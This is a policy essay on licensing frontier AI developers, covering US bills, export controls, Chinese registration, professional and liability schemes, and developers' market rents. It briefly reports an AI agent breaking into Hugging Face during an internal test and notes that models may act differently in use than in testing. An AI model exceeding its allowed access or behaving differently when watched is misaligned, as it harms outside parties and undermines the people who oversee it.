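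Ten days later the Commerce Department applied export controls to Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models, which temporarily ended public access to them. Under export law, sharing a controlled technology with a foreigner inside the United States can count as exporting it, so a company that cannot check every user's nationality may have to withdraw a product from everyone. Rep. Lieu's office, which was then promoting a shutdown law, said the department "had to awkwardly use an export law" because the models were so good at hacking.

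On 26 June OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to only a small group of partners, whose participation it had disclosed to the government. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, called this "bad news" and said the government had requested the restriction. On 8 July Axios reported that the administration had approved a broad launch.

The Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* argues that these steps together amount to licensing, although no single one does. OpenAI agreed to wait, but it had just seen what happened to Anthropic. The think tank, a frequent critic of Trump, concedes that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate, but objects that officials now decide, without a statute and mostly in secret, which standards a model must meet, who gets it early and when the public may have it. The administration reportedly finished its framework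 in early August and declined to publish it.

The administration says developers take part voluntarily. The Associated Press' *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026) reports that Trump prefers "self-policing". The administration is right in one respect, since the June order did not make it an offence to release a new model without asking permission. A power to remove a product is not a licence either, since a food agency can recall a cheese without licensing the people who make it.

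The GPT-5.6 episode fits that account less well, because OpenAI had a product ready to sell and waited for officials to agree. The episodes involve only two developers and less than four weeks, so they are weak evidence for a general rule.

If this is licensing, it is a poor way to sustain a duty. A barrister knows what the cab-rank rule requires, but a developer has no published list of duties and no clear way to appeal. It does have a strong reason to please officials, as did the law firms that promised free work to the White House in 2025. The Defense Department had been fighting Anthropic in court since February, so a developer might reasonably conclude that getting along with the government matters as much as being careful.

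### The bills in Congress

By early December, three bills proposed writing approval or testing into law. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026), published in a newsletter that favours strict regulation, compares them. All three would create a regulator within the Commerce Department, require evaluations of advanced models, and let the government block dangerous ones. None would override stronger state laws.

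Senator Adam Schiff introduced the MONITOR Act on 3 December, according to Targeted News Service. It is the only one of the three that Hashim and colleagues call a full licensing regime. A developer would need approval before releasing an advanced model, and independent verification organisations would test it. The approval applies to a model, so it would not reserve the market for the company that made it.

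In MeriTalk's *Schiff Rejects AI Industry Self-Policing, Calls for Federal Oversight*, Schiff describes a global "collective action problem" in which companies that put safety first risk falling behind. His reasons have little to do with economic rent. By this argument, a licensing law benefits a careful developer because its rivals have to be careful too. That would help in the race model of Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, where teams cut safety to win. The developer loses this benefit if its main rival is outside the law's reach.

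Representatives Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer published an outline of the SAFE AI Act on 19 November. *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Rep. Sara Jacobs's office, 2026) lists safety frameworks, incident reports, civil penalties and emergency powers to stop a dangerous model. Hashim and colleagues consider the subsequent draft the strongest of the three. Under that draft, government evaluators would work inside AI companies and test models before the companies used them, even internally. Schiff had called independent monitors inside companies one of the most promising suggestions in *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands* (2026).

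Testing before internal use matters because approval before release comes too late to prevent some accidents. In July OpenAI disclosed that an agent built on its models had broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The breach began during an internal test and involved a model that OpenAI had not released.

The SAFE draft would also let the Commerce Department's AI standards centre, CAISI, limit how fast a developer's models gain capabilities and set a minimum level of human oversight. CAISI could in effect ban fully automated AI research. Developers would also be liable when their models took unintended actions against outsiders. Commerce could issue emergency orders almost immediately, but most of the other rules would start after 18 months, which would give developers a reason to do their riskiest work before then.

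The FRONTIER Act began as something closer to a bargain. The version that Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced in July barred states from adding obligations for AI developers on risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting, which would have spared developers from following many different sets of rules. ARI, an advocacy group, objected that the states would lose these powers at once while the private audit market "will take years to set up", so developers would have received the benefit well before they performed much of the duty.

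On 19 November Trahan published a revised summary of the bill, which would let stronger state laws remain in force. This change removes most of what developers stood to gain. Obernolte had not formally signed on to the new version by early December. The revised bill is the least prescriptive of the three and contains no binding federal safety standards.

A fourth bill, the American AI Security Act, would have the National Security Agency (NSA) review new models for their ability to help with serious cyber attacks or with chemical, biological or radiological weapons. Representatives Josh Gottheimer and Mike Lawler introduced it on 10 November. The NSA would have 30 days, extendable by another 30. The developer would generally have to follow the NSA's recommendations before deploying the model, but could deploy it if the government missed the deadline.

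This default protects developers from officials who never answer, but it also means that an understaffed agency would let models through unexamined. If a developer replaces its best model every six months, a 60-day review would take up about a third of each model's time as its best product. Rivals that also had to wait would gain nothing from the delay.

Bills that do not pass by 3 January lapse with the old Congress. Democrats will control the new one while Trump keeps the White House. According to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026), this divided control makes the scope and timing of any AI law uncertain.

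### Licences for the inspectors

MONITOR and FRONTIER both depend on private verifiers, so they would create a new profession with a duty to the public. A verifier that a developer chooses and pays has a reason to keep the developer happy, as the auditor Arthur Andersen had with Enron. The July version of FRONTIER includes a yearly report to Congress on whether the verifiers remain independent of the AI industry, according to *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026), from Rep. Trahan's office. The report would help Congress notice a loss of independence but would not change who pays the verifiers.

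In 2026 California enacted SB 813, which sets up a framework for independent verification organisations, and AB 1405, which creates a state register of AI auditors and sets standards for their independence. On 18 November Governor Gavin Newsom proposed going further. According to Random Lengths News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026), the state would set minimum standards for all AI companies, require independent testing from training onwards, and be able to order a shutdown in an emergency. It could also cap the use of AI to design successor AI systems.

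Gottheimer thinks outside testers can help developers but lack the capacity and security clearances to replace government reviews. That seems right for weapons, where the test questions may be secret. For most other risks, the government would have to compete with AI companies for the same few experts, whether it hired testers itself or relied on outside ones.

### A charter like a bank's

Representative Pramila Jayapal's National AI Charter Act, a framework that is not yet a bill, draws on the licensing of national banks. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Pramila Jayapal Pitches Bank-Style Federal Charters for AI Companies* (2026), Congress would decide whether to charter any AI company worth at least $1 billion, and a new federal authority would issue charters to smaller ones. Charters would need reapproval every ten years, and charter fees would fund the authority.

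Chartered companies would have a legal duty to prevent systemic risks and public harm. Executives would certify safety and compliance every quarter under penalty of perjury. Boards would include a safety specialist, a union representative and a public-interest advocate. Federal inspectors could trigger a shutdown directly. High-risk systems would need approval before release, as under MONITOR.

Jayapal would also separate AI companies from other businesses. A company could own AI infrastructure, such as chips and data centres, or AI systems, but not both. It could not operate in search or social media, or own a bank, a retailer or a drug company. These rules would prevent most subsidies from other businesses. A search company, for example, could no longer sell AI below cost and cover the loss from advertising, so specialised developers would find it easier to earn a profit. But a developer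 with no other business would also have no outside profits to pay for its safety work in a bad year.

Of the American schemes, this one has the most elements of a functionalist bargain, with substantial duties and some protection from rivals with outside money. Companies would have to pay fees and sell some of their businesses. Congress could refuse to renew a charter, but only after ten years, which is a long time in this industry. The framework does not define "AI company", so it is unclear how many businesses would need a charter.

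Having Congress approve individual companies would resemble the way American legislatures granted most corporate charters until the nineteenth century. Legislatures then turned to general laws, partly because companies had bribed legislators for favours.

### How big a developer must be

Each scheme needs a way to exempt students and small firms. *Congress moves at tech pace*, an analysis of the July FRONTIER Act, explains that the bill requires frontier developers, defined as anyone who has trained a model with more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations, to publish safety information and report incidents. Larger developers have further duties, which depend on their research spending. Rep. Obernolte's office said this would let smaller innovators build technology instead of "navigating unnecessary federal red tape". The bill's definition of catastrophic risk covers incidents that kill or seriously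 injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion of damage, according to *The FRONTIER Act* (2026) from Rep. Trahan's office.

The AI Kill Switch Act would require developers to keep the ability to shut down their systems and would let the Department of Homeland Security order them to do so. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) reports that the bill covers systems that took more than $100 million of computing to train, but that a system offered to others must also have earned its operator at least $500 million in the previous year.

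A revenue test has two weaknesses. A new system has no revenue from the previous year, yet people know least about it in its first weeks on the market. And a company that gives its model away, supported by profits from elsewhere, could build one of the most capable models in the world without ever meeting the test. Research spending is a better measure because it covers subsidised entrants like this one.

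Anthropic also proposed thresholds in a 2025 transparency framework, suggesting that it cover developers with annual revenue of around $100 million or research and capital spending of around $1 billion. In October 2026 Politico published a draft federal bill that the company had been circulating to lawmakers. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, judged the bill much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and thought it might make a dangerous release legally harder to prevent than it already was.

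Six weeks later Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, outlined stricter rules. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* reports that the rules include government power to block unsafe models and a possible wait of 60 to 90 days before a developer could use a powerful new model to build its successor. The change may reflect new evidence about the risks or the reception of the first draft.

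Fixed fines deter developers less as their revenue grows. The July FRONTIER Act set penalties of up to $1 million per violation per day, and the Kill Switch Act would allow $20 million a day for defying an emergency order. A developer that earned $20 billion a year from a model would take in about $55 million a day. The first fine would cost it less than 2 per cent of that revenue and the second about 36 per cent, while losing permission to sell the model would cost it all of it.

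### Registration in China

China has required something like a licence since August 2023. Under its interim measures on generative AI, providers must pass a security assessment and register with the Cyberspace Administration of China if they offer the public a service that could influence opinion or mobilise people. A 2024 technical standard asks them to build a bank of at least 500 questions that the model should refuse, and the model must refuse at least 95 per cent of those used in a test. A provider that breaks the rules can be ordered to suspend its service.

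Many of the duties concern political content, so they protect the government at least as much as the public. The measures do not apply to models that a company develops but does not offer to the public in mainland China, so they exclude the kind of internal use that led to the Hugging Face breach.

China's Cyberspace Administration had registered 302 services by the end of 2024, so a compulsory permit evidently does not have to limit the market to a few protected firms. But Chinese providers as a group have some shelter from foreign rivals, because American chatbots such as ChatGPT are not officially available in China.

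### Licences for engineers

In *AI's Hippocratic Oath* (2024), the law professor Chinmayi Sharma proposes licensing individual engineers instead of companies, and allowing only licensed engineers to build commercial AI products. The engineers would agree on technical standards for different fields and discipline one another. She argues that engineers now build what their profit-seeking employers tell them to, and that a profession would give them the standing to refuse.

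This is the traditional professional bargain. Employers would pay for it through higher wages and their customers through higher prices, and an engineer who broke the rules could lose the right to practise. Protected entry would also prevent an employer from handing the job to an unlicensed engineer when a licensed one refused to release an unsafe model.

American engineering licences are a discouraging precedent for licensing AI developers. Most states require a licence to offer engineering services to the public but exempt engineers who work for manufacturers and similar companies. An AI licence with that exemption would exclude nearly everyone it was meant to cover. The organisation that sets American engineering examinations introduced one for software engineers in 2013, but few employers required the credential, and only 81 people took the exam in five sittings before it was dropped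 in 2019.

Employment could also make it harder for licensed engineers to uphold their duties. An engineer at an AI company who refuses improper instructions may lose a job, whereas a barrister who does so loses a client, and only a few companies do comparable work. Doctors seem to have given less free care as they became employees. Licensed engineers may also face competition from AI systems, since the Associated Press notes that today's frontier models write their own internal code. The law would then have to require a licensed person to approve the work, and that person would need enough time and understanding to review it properly.

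### Liability protection as payment

Dean Ball, a policy writer who later worked in the Trump White House, proposed a different incentive in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025). The government would license private bodies to set safety standards. A developer could choose to join one and submit to its audits. In return, it could not be sued for harm that other people caused by misusing its models, unless it had been reckless, deceitful or grossly negligent. The private body could withdraw this protection from a developer that broke the standards, and the government could close a private body that ignored breaches.

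Suppose a developer expects misuse lawsuits to cost it $50 million a year, and meeting the standards costs $20 million. Joining saves it $30 million a year, which it loses if the private body expels it. New competitors could halve its profits without changing that saving, as long as it still had as many users and lawsuits. So liability protection, unlike rent, keeps much of its value when entry is easy, and the government can give it to any number of developers.

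Under this protection, people injured by misuse bear the losses. If someone uses a chatbot to plan a fraud, the victim can sue the fraudster, who may have no money, but not the developer. Where lawsuits against developers would fail anyway, the protection has little value to them, and they have hardly any reason to join. The SAFE draft would make developers liable for more of what their models do. A similar rule for misuse would make Ball's bargain more attractive to them.

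Developers could also look for the most lenient private body, as companies might look for a compliant auditor. Ball relies on the government to withdraw the licences of lax bodies. Doing so would disrupt every developer that depended on the body, so officials might hesitate, as regulators did to close insolvent thrifts.

An early version of California's SB 813 used the same idea and would have helped certified developers defend themselves against injury claims. Ball's scheme is voluntary and limits developers' liability, but it is closer to the functionalist bargain than MONITOR is, because developers who accept the duty get a benefit they would not otherwise have.

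| Scheme | What the holder gets | Who bears most of the cost | How the holder loses it |
|---|---|---|---|
| MONITOR Act | Permission to release a model | Developers, through testing and delay | Regulator refuses approval |
| SAFE AI draft | Permission to deploy | Developers, including wider liability | Commerce blocks the model |
| FRONTIER Act, July | Relief from some state rules | Developers, and states that lose powers | Emergency order suspends the model |
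| American AI Security Act | Permission to deploy, within 60 days at most | Developers, through delay; the NSA reviews | Developer does not follow NSA advice |
| Jayapal's charter | Right to operate; fewer rivals with outside money | Companies, through fees and separation | Congress or the authority refuses renewal |
| Chinese registration | Permission to serve the public | Providers, through assessments | Authority suspends the service |
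| Sharma's licence | Exclusive right to build commercial AI | Employers and customers | Professional discipline |
| Ball's certification | Protection from misuse lawsuits | People whom misuse injures | Private body withdraws it |

### The case for licensing in 2023

Much of the current debate goes back to 2023. That May, Altman told a Senate committee that a new agency should license the development of AI above a certain capability level and be able to withdraw the licence. Two months later, Markus Anderljung and 23 co-authors, some of them from leading AI companies, published *Frontier AI Regulation*.

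They gave three reasons why frontier models need unusual rules. Dangerous abilities can appear unexpectedly, even after release, developers find it hard to make a released model reliably safe, and the abilities can spread quickly once somebody steals, copies or publishes the model. They recommended that governments develop safety standards and require developers to register and report. To enforce the standards, governments could give a supervisor power to penalise breaches, or they could require licences to deploy, and perhaps to develop, frontier models. They pointed to aviation and drug manufacturing, where companies already need permission in advance.

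Anderljung and his co-authors treated licensing as a way to prevent accidents and did not suggest that developers needed protected profits to behave well. They recognised that licensing could reduce competition and recommended it only for the most dangerous activities. One co-author, Gillian Hadfield, later joined the group that advised Newsom on his 2026 proposals.

### Capture by developers and by politicians

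Friedman's suspicion of licensing applies when an industry asks for it. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, argued in *Licensing Is Neither Feasible nor Effective for Addressing AI Risks* (2023) that licences would concentrate the market in a few companies. If thousands of businesses then relied on the same model, they would share its flaws. Large developers would also employ most of the people who understood the technology well enough to write the standards.

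Supporters point out that size thresholds exempt small firms, but a firm loses the exemption once it becomes good enough to threaten the leaders, and must then bear the full cost of compliance. An extra $20 million for audits is minor for a company that spends billions on computing. A two-month wait for approval could matter more, particularly if established developers knew the officials and newcomers did not. The risk of capture therefore depends heavily on how much discretion a scheme gives officials.

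Politicians can also capture a licensing system. The Center for American Progress warns that a president could approve one company's model while holding back a rival's, perhaps to favour a company in which his family had invested. It wants any restriction to come with public disclosure, access to the courts and perhaps a power for Congress to override the decision. An override would be hard to design because, since *INS v. Chadha* (1983), Congress has been unable to cancel an executive decision by its own vote alone. It would need to pass a new law, which the president could veto.

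### Free speech and delegated power

American courts are especially suspicious of rules that stop people publishing without official permission. In the 1990s a graduate student, Daniel Bernstein, challenged export rules that required a licence to publish encryption software. In 1999 a federal appeals panel held that his source code was protected speech and that the rules gave officials too much discretion. The full court withdrew that opinion to rehear the case, and the government then relaxed the rules. Another appeals court held in *Junger v. Daley* (2000) that the First Amendment protects source code. Developers could cite these cases to challenge export controls like those of 12 June, or rules that require approval before release.

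One answer is that nobody can read the billions of numbers in a trained model the way programmers read source code. A government that tests whether a model can help make a nerve agent is concerned with what the software does. The argument is weaker if the licence covers the opinions a model expresses. The Center for American Progress fears that officials might secretly demand changes to a model's political content before approving the model.

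Courts can sometimes uphold a rule even when they treat it as censorship. In *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), the Supreme Court required film licensing to include a quick decision, prompt review by a judge, and a censor who carries the burden of proof. The deadlines in the American AI Security Act would help meet the first requirement. A secret framework with no deadline would probably fail all three.

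A law that let a private verifier block a release on its own would be more vulnerable to legal challenge than one that left the final decision to the Commerce Department. The Supreme Court upheld the telephone levy in 2025 partly because a private company only advised the FCC, which made the decisions.

### Whether regulators could make it work

Any threshold based on the amount of computing used in training goes out of date. Anson Ho and colleagues estimated in *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (2024) that the computing needed to reach a given level of performance halved about every eight months. At that rate, a model that takes 10²⁶ operations to train today could be matched in two years with an eighth as many, well below the FRONTIER threshold. Supporters can answer that the law is meant to track the most capable models, and that a regulator could lower the limit. But an ability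 that was dangerous in the first model is still dangerous in a later, cheaper one that far more people can afford to build.

Testing is also getting harder. Nat Purser of the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute, which supports compulsory audits, told Associated Press that it was becoming harder to understand why models behave as they do. A model that passes every test may still behave differently in use. Medical licensing authorities have the same difficulty with doctors, and deal with it partly by monitoring them after they qualify. The SAFE draft's resident evaluators could do something similar, but a single review before release could not.

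Enforcement is easiest when a developer runs the model on its own computers, because a regulator can order it to cut off every user at once. A regulator cannot recall an open-weight model that people have already downloaded. A licence could still forbid an American company to publish one, but a foreign company beyond the law's reach could publish a similar model. Licensed developers would then have to compete with a company that did not have the same duties.

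## How well protected the leading AI developers are

A regulator can only threaten a developer with the loss of profits that the developer has or expects. None of the bills before Congress would limit the number of AI developers, so those profits would have to come from existing barriers to entry. The most obvious is the cost of computing power.

### Computing power as a barrier

On 26 October 2026 Anthropic filed a public prospectus for a stock market listing. The company spent $8.95 billion on computing in the first half of the year, of which only $2.38 billion went on serving customers, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*. Most of the rest paid for training, research and the company's own use of its models. A new competitor would have to spend heavily on the same things before it had a comparable model to sell.

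Few developers can afford as much computing as the leaders. In 2025 Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on it as the Chinese developers MiniMax and Zhipu AI combined, according to *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), an essay from Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress. The essay considers how a developer with a tenth of the computing might keep up. Inventing more efficient methods is difficult because richer rivals can run more experiments and pay junior researchers about twice as much. Copying the leaders' methods could take too long, since a new training run might last three months, during which the leaders move on. The most promising approach is distillation, which means training a model on the answers of a better one. The essay's rough guess is that distillation cuts the computing needed several times over, which would narrow a tenfold gap but not close it.

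General gains in efficiency have a similar effect. They shorten each lead by making it cheaper every year to match an old model. Taking the lead remains expensive, however, because the leaders apply the same methods with more computing power.

Advanced chips are also scarce. American export controls limit what Chinese developers can buy, and Anthropic says its customers have consistently wanted more computing capacity than it had. When every seller is short of capacity, cutting prices wins few customers because there are no spare servers for them. This keeps prices up, although chip owners can take much of the benefit by charging developers more.

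This support may not last. Tom's Hardware estimates that Anthropic's five largest computing contracts will cost about $103 billion a year once suppliers deliver the capacity, while its revenue in the second quarter was running at about $46 billion a year. Understanding AI's *Anthropic's financials are surprisingly strong* calculates that annual revenue must reach hundreds of billions of dollars to recoup the spending. Anthropic must pay for much of the capacity even if it doesn't use it. The spending keeps entrants out, but it could later start a price war, because a developer with idle servers gains from any sale that covers the small extra cost of serving the customer.

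### How far behind the followers are

Epoch AI estimated that open-weight models trailed the best closed models by an average of four months between January and May 2026. For each day, it took the open model with the highest score on an index of many tests and looked for the last date on which the best closed model had not been significantly better. This method is generous to open models, because it counts them as level even if they come out ahead in only 5 per cent of recalculated scores. When Epoch AI required the open model's score to be higher outright, the lag grew to six months.

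The lag also depends on the task. Epoch AI's list of findings, *Open-weight models*, reports longer lags in cyber skills and in a test of assembling furniture from photographs. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) found that the lag in cyber skills had narrowed from 6–10 months to 4–7 months. On another general index, *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) found that the Chinese open model GLM-5.2 matched a closed model released 3.4 months earlier.

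| Measured by | Ability | Lag of open models |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | General index | 4 months, or 6 on the stricter test |
| yaroslavvb, June 2026 | General index | 3.4 months, for GLM-5.2 |
| Epoch AI, September 2026 | Furniture assembly | About 7 months |
| Epoch AI, October 2026 | Cyber | 6–7 months |
| AISI, 2026 | Cyber | 4–7 months |

The general figures probably make open models look better than they are. Developers can tune a model to well-known public tests, and *How far behind are open models* found that such tests understate the gap between open and closed models by almost a factor of two. The Commerce Department's CAISI judged GLM-5.2 significantly less capable in cyber than the strongest closed American models. Leading developers also hold back some of their best models, so public indexes can't include them.

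Even so, prices have fallen quickly. Morningstar, an investment research firm, estimated that processing a given amount of text at a fixed level of performance cost $17 at the end of 2024 and 50 cents in October 2026, according to TechCentral.ie's *Anthropic's record IPO faces some big questions*. By that estimate, the price fell 97 per cent, halving about every four months. At that rate, a developer whose model had not improved for a year could charge only about a seventh of its old price.

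### Why a lag is not a commercial lead

A four-month lead on an index can be worth a great deal or almost nothing, depending on what customers need. Open models handled more than half of the text on Vercel, a platform that routes requests to different AI models, in August 2026, up from 13 per cent in April. Yet Anthropic still received nearly two thirds of the spending, TechCentral.ie reports. It therefore earned at least roughly twice as much per unit of text as the open models did. Vercel's customers are mostly software developers, and a model that makes slightly fewer mistakes may save them hours of work.

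The same lead may earn developers nothing on routine work. In Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (2026), Raffi Krikorian of Mozilla compares using a frontier model for everyday jobs to driving a Ferrari to the supermarket. He says adequate models can cost up to 50 times less.

Good test scores do not win customers immediately, either. In *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) recall the excitement over DeepSeek's open model R1 in January 2025, but say nobody used it for economically valuable work. They consider two newer Chinese models, GLM 5.3 and Kimi K3, capable of many of the programming tasks behind Anthropic's growth. Meanwhile, the average lag on Epoch's index had grown from three months to four, so anyone watching only the index would have thought the leaders' position was improving.

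The leading developer's closest rival is usually another developer of closed models. None of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google has kept the lead for long. Anthropic's revenue grew by 145 per cent in the second quarter of 2026 but by 45 per cent in the third. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, attributes the slowdown partly to users' dislike of several of its models and to the strength of OpenAI's Astra. In the race model of Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, the leader's caution depends on its lead over the runner-up, so the gap between closed developers matters more than the leader's gap over open ones.

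The Indian Express' *What Anthropic's IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues* reports that a group of customers who spent $100 with Anthropic a year earlier now spend about $900. This is strong evidence of demand, but it does not show that these customers would stay if a rival had a better model.

### What the leader earns

Tom's Hardware estimates that Anthropic kept 85 cents of each dollar of revenue in the first half of 2026 after the cost of serving customers, and 66 cents after also subtracting marketing and resellers' fees. A year earlier the figures were 12 cents and 2 cents.

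Most of the 66 cents is not rent, because Anthropic has to keep paying for research to stay in the market. More than 80 per cent of its revenue in the latest quarter came from models less than six months old. A developer has to train a new model every few months, unlike a doctor, whose initial training serves for a career of perhaps forty years.

After research and other costs, the company made an operating loss of $693 million in the half-year. But it made its first quarterly operating profit, close to $1 billion, between April and June, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's IPO filing opens the books on what it costs to build*. Tully (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers*, emphasises an adjusted operating profit of $1.62 billion for the half-year. That figure excludes pay in shares, a real cost of keeping researchers whom rivals want to hire.

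Even the unadjusted profit for the second quarter may include some rent. Mowshowitz notes that Anthropic had raised $141 billion and still had $131 billion, so it had used up only about $10 billion of its investors' money. A 10 per cent return on that would be $1 billion a year, which is about what the company earned in three months. But one quarter is a short record, and 10 per cent is probably too low a standard because investors in risky companies need profits from the winners to cover losses on the others.

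Investors evidently expect much larger profits. Reports before the listing valued Anthropic at between $1.5 trillion and $2 trillion. Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO filing shows revenue surge, massive losses* puts the company's book assets at $147 billion, less than a tenth of that. By Keeley's method for banks, Anthropic would have a great deal to lose. But much of the gap reflects hopes of growth, and the research firm New Constructs called the listing "an unprecedented test of investor gullibility".

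The longer a developer expects those profits to last, the more the fear of losing them deters it from neglecting its duties. The firm in the earlier example earns a rent of 100 a year, has a duty that costs 20 a year and uses a discount rate of 10 per cent. Neglecting the duty for four months saves it about 7. If the rent will last for ever, the licence is worth 800, so a 1 per cent chance of losing it is enough to make the firm perform the duty. If rivals will catch up in four months and end the rent, the licence is worth only about 27, and the chance of losing it has to be at least 25 per cent. A developer confident of renewing its lead is closer to the first case, and one that has begun to fall behind is closer to the second.

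Mowshowitz thinks Anthropic's core business plan is to use its models to build better ones, and that the company expects to lose to its rivals if this fails. If he is right, much of the profit that a regulator could threaten to take away depends on rapid progress, which the regulator may also want to slow. A rule that slowed only Anthropic would then reduce that profit, leaving the company with less to lose by breaking the rule.

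### Money from other businesses and investors

Anthropic grew by selling below its full costs. Investors covered its operating losses, which came to about $11.6 billion from 2023 to 2025, on revenue of $5 billion. In the first half of 2025, its customers paid slightly more than it cost to serve them, but its total computing bill was twice its revenue. Investors were thus providing a cross-subsidy from outside the company, although much of the money paid for developing better models, not just for low prices.

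Anthropic now competes with companies that have other sources of income. Google and Meta earn large profits from advertising, and Microsoft sells cloud computing. Substantially all of Anthropic's revenue comes from AI, so it could pay for a price war from its cash but not from another business. In June, Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) warned that Anthropic's lead could be fleeting, particularly because Google planned to raise $80 billion for its own AI expansion. SpaceX, which owns the AI developer xAI, raised $86 billion that month.

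Google and Amazon are also Anthropic's shareholders, suppliers and resellers. According to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday*, Anthropic warned investors that the big cloud providers might favour their own models in pricing, placement or access to computing. In the law office example, the supermarket chain would also own the office's building and part of the firm. Such a competitor has unusual power over its rival, but loses money if the rival fails.

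Outsiders can rarely tell whether a low price reflects efficiency or subsidy. In July OpenAI cut the price of one of its flagship models by 80%. The cut could reflect cheaper methods or investors' willingness to bear losses. OpenAI's prospectus, which might help outsiders tell, is still confidential.

Some companies give their models away to support another business. Alibaba can release a model free and charge for the computers people run it on. Meta's Mark Zuckerberg argued in 2024 that open release would bring in outside programmers to improve Meta's models, which the company can use in its own products. Such policies change often, according to Epoch's essay. Meta and Alibaba have since moved towards closed models, while the Chinese company Baidu moved towards open ones after DeepSeek's success. A specialist developer's rent therefore depends partly on decisions that other companies make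 to support their advertising or cloud sales.

### How much of a lead a review uses up

Suppose a new model earns its developer an extra $10 million a day for 120 days, roughly Epoch's four-month lag, because the developer can charge more than its rivals. A 30-day review before release would use up a quarter of that time, cutting the extra income from $1.2 billion to $900 million. A 60-day review, the longest the American AI Security Act would allow, would use up half. If the advantage lasted seven months, as the lag does on some tests, a 60-day review would use up a little under a third.

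This calculation assumes that rivals keep catching up while the model is under review, which is true of those approaching the same level through their own research. But a developer that relies on distillation cannot begin until it has access to the model, and others may need to see a release to learn what is possible. After OpenAI released o1, the first reasoning model, several developers produced their own within months. If rivals are imitators of this kind, the 120 days would start at release, so the review would delay the extra income without reducing it much.

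A review therefore hurts the leader most when a close competitor is outside the law and does not need to copy. Chinese developers may or may not fit that description. Axios reports that in July Moonshot released a model that rivalled the best American ones on important tests, ten weeks after Anthropic's chief executive had estimated that China was six to twelve months behind in the most dangerous cyber abilities. Both claims could be right, because they rest on different measures.

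### Whom the licences would keep out

A professional licence places its heaviest burden on people trying to enter the profession. A law student, for example, has to pay for years of training before serving a first client. Size thresholds for AI developers instead place the duties on established developers and exempt small entrants.

The thresholds may also exempt strong competitors. Epoch AI estimates that training Moonshot's Kimi K2.5, released in January 2026, took about 5.8 × 10²⁴ operations, roughly a seventeenth of the threshold in the July version of the FRONTIER Act. Yet the model scored within two points of GPT-5, which had been OpenAI's flagship less than six months earlier. Such estimates are rough, and Moonshot's later models may have used far more computing. Moonshot is also a Chinese company, so an American regulator might have little power over it even if its models exceeded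 the threshold.

An exempt competitor avoids the cost of the duties, but this may have little effect on sales. Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro already costs half as much as Claude Opus 5.5, Anthropic's flagship. If safety testing added 2 per cent to the price of Opus, few customers would switch.

Exemptions do more harm to a duty to refuse dangerous work. In October Epoch AI reported that GLM 5.3 had turned published security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks, at roughly $1,000 each, before users received the fixes. A licensed developer that refuses such requests gives up some business, but anyone who has downloaded GLM 5.3 can still make the attacks. The White House's voluntary reviews have the same gap, since they reportedly do not cover open models (The Next Web, *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't*).

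Requiring approval before release could still protect large developers from new American rivals, because large developers can sell their older models and draw on their reserves during a review. At the rate of early 2026, Anthropic's cash would have paid its computing bills for more than seven years. A start-up with $200 million in the bank, costs of $20 million a month and nothing else to sell would use up a fifth of its money during a 60-day review. It might also find it harder to raise money if it could not promise investors a release date.

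That supports Zhang's (2024) general objection, in *Regulating Chatbot Output via Inter-Informational Competition*, that licensing chatbots would damage competition. Zhang also thinks that competition between sources of information already limits some harms, such as misinformation. This argument does not extend to cyber attacks, because an attacker needs only one supplier willing to help, and more competition means more suppliers to try.

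A review would do little to protect the leading developers from foreign companies. It would also do little to protect them from one another, since all of them can withstand the delay. Export controls on chips probably protect American developers more than any of the proposed licences would. Epoch's essay predicts that the controls, together with China's difficulties in making its own chips, will prevent Chinese developers from narrowing the gap much for two or three years. The American government adopted the controls mainly for national security, and the developers who benefit from them have no public-service duties in return.

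## How AI developers kept their safety commitments under competition

Since 2023 the leading AI developers have made public safety promises that no federal law required. Their record is a rough test of how competition affects a duty that no statute makes binding. State laws come closest to making these promises binding. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act require large developers to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks, but each company largely decides how strict its framework is.

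### Anthropic's pledge to pause

In September 2023, Anthropic published the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy. The company promised to introduce stricter safeguards if a model reached a certain level of dangerous ability, such as helping people to make biological weapons. It also committed to "temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if its safeguards fell behind, according to the original wording quoted by PC Gamer. The promise applied regardless of what other developers did.

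Anthropic kept its safety policy while the cost of doing so was fairly low. In May 2025 it activated its third level of safeguards, which includes software that blocks dangerous questions about chemical and biological weapons. Anthropic (2026) later wrote that it had done this alone and at reasonable cost, and that OpenAI and Google DeepMind had adopted broadly similar policies within months of Anthropic adopting its own.

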